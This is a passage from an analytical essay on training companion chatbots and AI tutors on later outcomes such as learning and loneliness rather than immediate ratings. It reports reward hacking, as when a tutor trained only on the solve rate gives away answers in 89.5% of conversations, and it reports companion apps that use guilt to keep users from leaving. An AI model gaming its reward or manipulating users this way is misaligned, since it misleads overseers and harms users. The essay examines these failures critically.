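Suppose the woman learns how companies train chatbots, thinks about it for a month, and still calls hers a friend. What should a developer conclude?

Whether someone who calls a chatbot her friend is making a factual mistake depends on what she believes. She may use "friend" for anything that gives her reliable company, without thinking that the chatbot cares about her. In that case she has made no factual mistake, and she disagrees with Aristotle about what friendship requires. Her rating is not evidence of mutual care, and neither is the rating of someone who enjoys a chatbot as fiction.

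If she believes that the chatbot cares, more reflection won't establish whether it does. Railton's adviser would know, but only because Railton stipulates that the adviser knows everything, and no real rater does.

Whether she should keep the companion is a separate question. Her ideal adviser might know that it is no friend and still want her to keep talking to it, if the conversations cheer her up and don't keep her from other people. An ideal-adviser theory is about what is good for her, so developers would misread it if they took the adviser's approval as proof of friendship.

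Sobel's objection about time becomes a practical problem for the developer here. Given the same full information, the woman might be appalled before she installs the app but grateful after two years of daily use. If the developer relies on her earlier judgment, he treats every change in her as damage, although human friends also change people, often for the better. If he relies on her later judgment, a product can earn approval by turning its users into people who approve of it.

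One way to choose between them is to ask how the change came about. The woman might have come to value the companion because it helped her through her father's illness, and she wouldn't mind learning everything about how it did so. Or she might have come to value it because it kept hinting that her sister didn't understand her. If she would feel cheated on learning that, her later approval deserves less weight. Either woman could still be wrong, but this test gives a developer a question to ask. It requires a record of what the chatbot did, since the user may not remember.

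### Proposals for longer horizons

Two groups of researchers argued in 2026 that developers should train assistants for people's long-term interests. In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies keep their usual assistants but also offer at least one mode trained and tested for later results, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. Users could choose whether this mode acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. It would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

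One of their examples is a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The reply that the other person is probably busy may be harmless once. Getting it every week for months can lead the user to put off looking at the situation honestly, even though no single reply gets a bad rating.

Anderson and colleagues describe several signals that could catch this, which take very different amounts of effort to collect. The easiest are features of a single reply that psychologists connect with wellbeing, such as whether it helps someone tolerate uncertainty. A harder method is to train a model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out. If a reply raises the predicted chance that the user will have no regrets from 40% to 55%, it immediately receives a reward of 0.15. Under this method, called potential-based shaping, a reply that raises false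 hopes early has its reward cancelled when the prediction falls again, provided the real outcome replaces the prediction at the end. The hardest signal to collect is a direct comparison of whole conversations by their later results.

The prediction method spreads a late reward over earlier replies, but as Anderson and colleagues make clear, someone still has to choose the outcome. They have not trained such an assistant, so they argue for the experiment without knowing how it would turn out.

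Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that the mode would be optional. This is a good answer for people who choose the mode, and it might even improve their immediate ratings, since someone who has asked for a coach expects criticism. But it leaves out people who prefer flattery, who may be most at risk. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can steer people even when they have a choice. On privacy, they ask for voluntary, minimal follow-ups and point out that companies already track engagement, which is hardly neutral.

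*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, reviews evidence that AI can be useful now but later harm people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. In one year-long study it cites, cancer specialists became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. A satisfaction survey in the first month would have recorded only the gains. The paper doesn't attribute all such harms to training on ratings, and much of its evidence concerns AI use in general, so that evidence can't show how much a different training signal would help.

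Denton and colleagues also warn against treating retention as a measure of long-term value. Developers of recommendation systems first optimized for clicks and later for what they called long-term value, but in practice they mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. Chai's 30-day retention figure has the same flaw.

Both papers address whose interests should count. The woman's sister has a stake in what the chatbot says about the quarrel, but she cannot rate its answer. Even the woman's perfectly considered judgment would leave out her sister's interests, unless the woman cared about being fair to her.

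### Few labels and changed judges

Immediate ratings are popular partly because they are cheap. Recchia and colleagues paid at least $17.50 for each carefully researched answer. At that price, the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small preference-data contract would buy fewer than 29,000 labels, all collected without a waiting period.

Later results are also noisy, because a chatbot is only one influence on someone's month. If one version of a companion improves users' lives by 0.05 standard deviations more than another, a developer needs about 6,300 follow-up answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of users reply to the follow-up, the test takes about 250,000 users. It then gives a single comparison between two versions and doesn't show which of the chatbot's replies made the difference. Detecting an immediate effect of half a standard deviation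 would take only about 63 people in each group. Denton and colleagues accept that diaries and repeated surveys don't scale well, and want researchers to develop ways of turning them into training objectives.

The people who answer late may not be typical either. Those who felt misled may have deleted the app, leaving mostly contented users to answer the question. The friendly chatbots in the four-week trial lost some of their appeal over time, which is a reason to ask later, but people also grew more attached to them. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that users' descriptions of themselves drift towards a chatbot's personality without the users noticing, so a rating after two years may reflect the companion's influence as well as the user's experience of it.

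Some mistakes never come to light. The boy may become a lawyer and never have to explain the sky again. The brother may die without telling anyone about the payments, so that the woman goes on thinking of Clara as a friend. Most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs showed no regret. A rating from any of these people ten years later would contain the same error as one from the first day, and a developer would probably trust the later rating more.

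## Tests of measured outcomes in place of ratings

The boy may never find out by himself that the sea answer is wrong, but a teacher could test his understanding in a minute by asking him why the sky is blue over a desert. His reply would be an outcome marker, a later, measurable result that is evidence of a good, in this case understanding. It doesn't depend on whether he or an annotator thought the lesson was clear. Researchers have begun to train AI tutors on such markers.

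### Rewarding the next right answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a mathematics tutor on the predicted chance that a student's next answer would be correct. At each point in a dialogue, they collected possible replies from a human tutor and three language models. A prediction model read the conversation and estimated y, the probability that the student would answer the tutor's next question correctly. GPT-4o separately graded each reply against a rubric of good teaching, which covered accuracy, useful hints and not giving away the final answer. If r is that grade on a scale from 0 to 1, each reply's score was

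$$s = \lambda y + (1 - \lambda)\, r$$

The researchers normally set λ, the weight on the predicted outcome, to 0.5. When two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, they marked the better one as chosen and trained a small Llama model on the pair.

In one dialogue, a woman buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student thinks she makes $60 on each dozen. The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries had cost her money and told the student to try again, which gave the student a predicted 33% chance of answering correctly. The predicted chance was 59% with GPT-4o's reply, which worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, and 84% with the trained tutor's reply, which asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?"

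Good teachers break problems into steps too, and the student needs that number. But asking an easier question is also the simplest way to get a right answer, and y would be even higher for a question that taught nothing. Only the rubric, which is an AI judge's opinion, discourages such questions.

Across the test set, the trained tutor's average predicted chance of getting a correct answer from the student was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors, who were crowd workers. It also nearly equalled GPT-4o on the rubric. However, no real students were tutored. The model that made these predictions had also helped choose the training pairs, and the researchers had checked its accuracy on dialogues in which GPT-3.5 played the student. When two university students ranked the replies by how likely they were to produce a correct answer, the trained tutor ranked highest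 on average, but the two rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06).

### Rewarding success after the lesson

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor for what the student could do after the whole conversation. The tutor was a small Qwen model and the student was a Llama model. They talked for up to 16 turns about a mathematics problem, and then the student attempted it several times. The reward was the share of correct attempts, r_sol, minus a penalty λ if an AI judge decided that the tutor had given the solution away or had been unhelpful:

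$$r = r_{\mathrm{sol}} - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{a judge rejects the conversation}]$$

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate | Conversations that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor mostly told the student the answer. The student attempted the problem with the conversation still in view, so it could copy that answer. With a penalty of λ = 0.75, giving the answer away earns a higher reward than an acceptable conversation only if it raises the solve rate by more than 75 percentage points.

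The penalty reintroduces opinion, since it depends on what the judges consider good teaching. But training on opinion alone did worse. When the researchers removed the solve rate from the reward, the tutor gave away only 3.4% of solutions, but the student's solve rate rose by just 7.6 points, a smaller gain than before the tutor was trained. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that the proper measure of learning is a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned to something new.

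### Students who are too easy to teach

A tutor trained on simulated students learns whatever works on them. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real middle-school pupils who had talked to human tutors on Eedi, a mathematics learning platform. When a real pupil had made a mistake, a language model prompted to act as that pupil made the same mistake in only about 1 to 3% of cases, or 19% if the prompt included a summary of how the pupil had behaved. Models fine-tuned on real dialogues, without such a summary, made the same mistake in 5 to 8% of cases. The prompted students also answered correctly too often and wrote in neat, complete sentences.

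This is a hard test because the same pupil might have made a different mistake on another day. Still, a tutor gets little practice at correcting real misconceptions if its students rarely have them. One of the prompts, which reproduced 2.2% of the mistakes, was lightly adapted from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used, though a different model played the student.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators on records of real learners in chess, English writing and mathematics. Its chess simulators predicted a particular player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 playing the same role. After guidance, they changed a wrong move to the right one 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

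The second pair of figures is harder to interpret because it measures how often the simulator reached the move the tutor was steering it towards, rather than how often it matched the real player's next move. A simulated student who understood every hint immediately would score 100%, but real students misread hints and sometimes ignore them. A high score could therefore mean that the simulator is too easy to teach.

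Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to reward a chess tutor. Competitive players judged 90.5% of this tutor's replies free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before reinforcement learning and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. Each tutor received 74 judgments, so the last two differ by only three replies. The top-rated tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board, which may account for much of its accuracy. The players rated explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that the tutor improved anyone's chess.

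*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of AI tutoring, covering research up to August 2026. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, 10 measured learning in people, and one tested delayed retention or transfer to new material. The review warns that faults in simulated students tend to make the tutor look better than it is, because they make the student easier to teach or reward the tutor for whatever the simulator happens to favour.

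### What a later test excludes

Suppose three tutors have each told the boy why the sky is blue and now want him to say why sunsets are red. One tells him that evening light crosses more air, which scatters most of the blue away, and then asks him why sunsets are red. Another makes him repeat that sentence until he knows it by heart. The third asks him what might happen to light that crosses more air, and lets him struggle. These are invented chances that he answers correctly:

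| Tutor | Sunset question, straight away | Sunset question, unaided, a week later | New question, unaided, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer away | 95% | 15% | 10% |
| Drills the sentence | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Lets him work it out | 60% | 55% | 50% |

In this example, training starts with the three teaching methods equally likely, and β, the weight of the penalty for drift, is 0.1. If the reward is based on the student's next answer, training makes giving the answer away about 33 times as common as letting him work it out. Testing him a week later without help excludes answers he could only copy. An examination similarly exposed the harm that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey. But with the delayed test as the reward, the drill becomes about 12 times as common as letting him work it out. A transfer problem, which requires him to apply the idea somewhere new, excludes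 the memorized sentence. With that test as the reward, letting him work it out becomes about 55 times as common as either of the other methods.

The two explanations should lead to different answers to the new question, as they would if it were about the sky over a desert. Asking about the colour of the Moon's daytime sky would not work, because both lead to the same answer. A boy who understands scattering can work out that the sky is black where there is no air, and a boy who believes the sea answer will also say black, since the Moon has no sea. If the developer rewards the same question every time, the second tutor will add it to the drill.

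A marker of learning can rise sharply even when pupils don't learn more. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee to practise mathematics with or without an AI tutor. Some also had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. Among pupils without AI, this rule raised the share who got three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it made no clear difference to their test results a week later.

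Extra attempts could explain most of the rise. A pupil with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly has a 25% chance of getting three in a row right within five questions, and a 51% chance within ten. The rule led pupils to complete about 4.6 more questions, so it could have raised the marker by roughly that much even if pupils learned nothing from it.

The AI tutor also made pupils more likely to answer correctly on the attempt after a mistake, a measure close to the one Scarlatos and colleagues optimized. Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly, those with AI scored about 3 points higher on the first exercise a week later, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant. Copying could not explain the higher scores, but a memorized procedure could, because the later questions were of the same type as the practice questions.

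### Trials with real learners

The most encouraging result comes from a five-month Python course in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave all students the same chatbot but randomized how the course chose their practice problems. Half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and ceiling, and updated these estimates from the student's attempts and chats. It then simulated many sequences of problems and chose the next problem from the sequence with the most predicted progress.

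The adaptive sequence raised scores on a final written exam, taken without digital devices, by 0.15 standard deviations among the 770 students in the analysis (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained more, and students with earlier Python experience hardly gained at all. So a system that pursues a predicted outcome can improve a real one. But the algorithm only chose problems, so it couldn't give students the answers, and the researchers didn't train the chatbot's replies on the exam results.

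Such results would also make noisy labels. If a developer picked one student from each group at random, the one with the better sequence would score higher on the exam only about 54% of the time. The Harvard students' feelings about lectures gave a clearer signal, but it supported the wrong conclusion.

In a smaller trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) tested an AI model fine-tuned for teaching. According to *Research Notes*, a summary from Stanford, pupils who worked with LearnLM succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone and 56% for those with fixed hints. Expert tutors checked every message and could rewrite it, so the result reflects the work of both the model and the tutors.

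Yet in the tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, two LearnLM models raised the simulated student's solve rate by only 1.5 and 4.3 points, less than any other tutor, and almost never gave away the answer. These versions may differ from the one used in the schools, but a developer who chose tutors by that solve rate would have rejected a model family that later did well with children.

Real outcomes also depend on whether pupils use the tool being tested. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in schools for two years and found gains similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Labels based on those pupils' test scores would mostly have reflected the effects of ordinary practice.

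### Candidate markers for friendship

There is no exam for friendship, but a developer could measure a few things that usually go with having a good friend and reward a companion chatbot when they improve.

| Marker | Is it a self-report? | How a counterfeit could pass | How a real friendship could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loneliness scale | Yes | Clara's paid letters cheer the woman up | She is grieving, and Ruth's letters can't change that |
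| Time with other people | Usually, though phone or location records could replace a diary | A chatbot nags her into going out | She and Ruth spend their free evenings writing to each other |
| Help given at a cost | Not if someone records what the helper gave up | Somebody secretly repays the helper | Ruth is too poor or ill to help |
| Behaviour when she wants to leave | No, since transcripts show it | A chatbot learns a gracious goodbye | A friend begs her to stay for one more drink |

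A loneliness scale asks about her life in general, so it is less tied to a single pleasant chat than a thumbs-up is. But it is still her own account. One common short questionnaire asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated, and each answer scores from 1 to 3. Suppose she starts at 9, the loneliest score. If a chatbot convinces her that it is her companion, her first answer may change from "often" to "hardly ever", and her score falls to 7 although nobody has phoned. The scale would then have counted the counterfeit as the cure. (In the month-long trials, such scores hardly moved anyway.)

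Measuring time with other people avoids that problem, because hours with a chatbot don't count. But a companion chatbot would score very well just by being so boring that its user goes out every night, or by sending her back to people who treat her badly.

Helping someone when it means giving something up is much closer to what people mean by friendship. With software, the company is the one that most obviously gives something up. When a chatbot suggests that the woman phone her sister, the company loses an hour of her attention. If the chatbot reliably makes such suggestions when they would help her, that is some evidence that the company has put her interests ahead of its own. It is weaker evidence about the chatbot, which loses nothing when she leaves.

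A companion chatbot's response to a user's goodbye is easy to observe. In "Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of users' farewells with tactics such as appeals to guilt. Passing this test proves little, though, because a chatbot can learn to say goodbye too readily, as Meta's did after training on heart reactions. The test is therefore better for ruling out companions that make users feel guilty for leaving than for approving those that let them go.

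Chai's and Meta's published accounts describe training on messages, regenerated replies, hearts and annotators' choices, none of which measures loneliness or time with friends. Anderson and colleagues proposed training an assistant on people's later wellbeing but had not built it. A developer using simulated users to speed this up would face the same difficulty as the tutors' developers. They would also have fewer records of real people to check the simulations against, because a chat log seldom shows whether someone's friendships lasted the year, while an Eedi transcript shows the pupil's next answer.

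### Paying for the marker

These markers are only evidence of friendship. A marker may be good evidence while nobody is rewarding it. Once training rewards it, the system is pushed to produce it by whatever means is easiest, which can create a new counterfeit that looks right on the measure the developer trusts.

Suppose that half of all penfriends are secretly paid, and that 80% of the real ones but only 5% of the paid ones would drive across town in an emergency. If a penfriend comes, the chance that the friendship is real rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or about 94%. Now suppose the payment starts to cover emergency visits as well, and 80% of the paid penfriends come. The same visit then leaves the chance at 50%, so it no longer distinguishes Ruth from Clara.

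This is especially awkward for help that involves sacrifice. Such help is impressive because the helper loses something by giving it, and a reward makes up the loss. A developer who trains a companion to make sacrifices rewards it for making them.

Tests of knowledge have the same problem in a milder form. A tutor can raise test scores by drilling the questions on the test, as teachers under pressure have long done. But the developer can write new questions. If the boy can explain deserts, sunsets and the Moon, and then a dozen things that neither he nor the tutor has seen before, it is hard to say what understanding he still lacks. On Alison Hills's account, understanding consists largely of abilities like these.

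### Several markers at once

A test can use several markers that are hard to fake. A chatbot might get a good loneliness score by flattering a woman who uses it, but it would also have to let her leave, recommend her sister's company over its own, and not drive her other friends away. Faking is worthwhile only while it is easier than providing the real thing, and each additional marker makes faking harder.

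Requiring a friendship to pass more markers excludes more counterfeits, but also more real friendships. Suppose a counterfeit passes each of four markers half the time, a real friendship passes each one 80% of the time, and the results are independent. Then 6% of counterfeits and 41% of real friendships pass all four. If the developer requires at least three, 31% of counterfeits and 82% of real friendships pass. A companion trained on too strict a standard would learn to avoid much of what real friends do.

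A company could also improve its users' loneliness scores and their time with other people without changing the chatbot, by advertising to people who already have plenty of friends. Comparing users with a randomly chosen group who don't get the chatbot would prevent that. Developers can also keep some markers out of training and use them only to check the finished system. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did something similar when they had a different AI model judge the trained tutor's conversations. A held-back marker stays informative for longer, but if the developer keeps discarding versions that fail it, the checks gradually become another form of selection.

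With enough markers, the easiest way for a companion to pass may be to treat the woman well. It would tell her when her sister had a point, stay out of the way of her other friendships and never make her feel guilty for logging off. That would be much better than a companion trained to keep her typing, and it might be all she wants. But Clara could do all of this for money, so even a companion that passed every test might not be fond of the woman.
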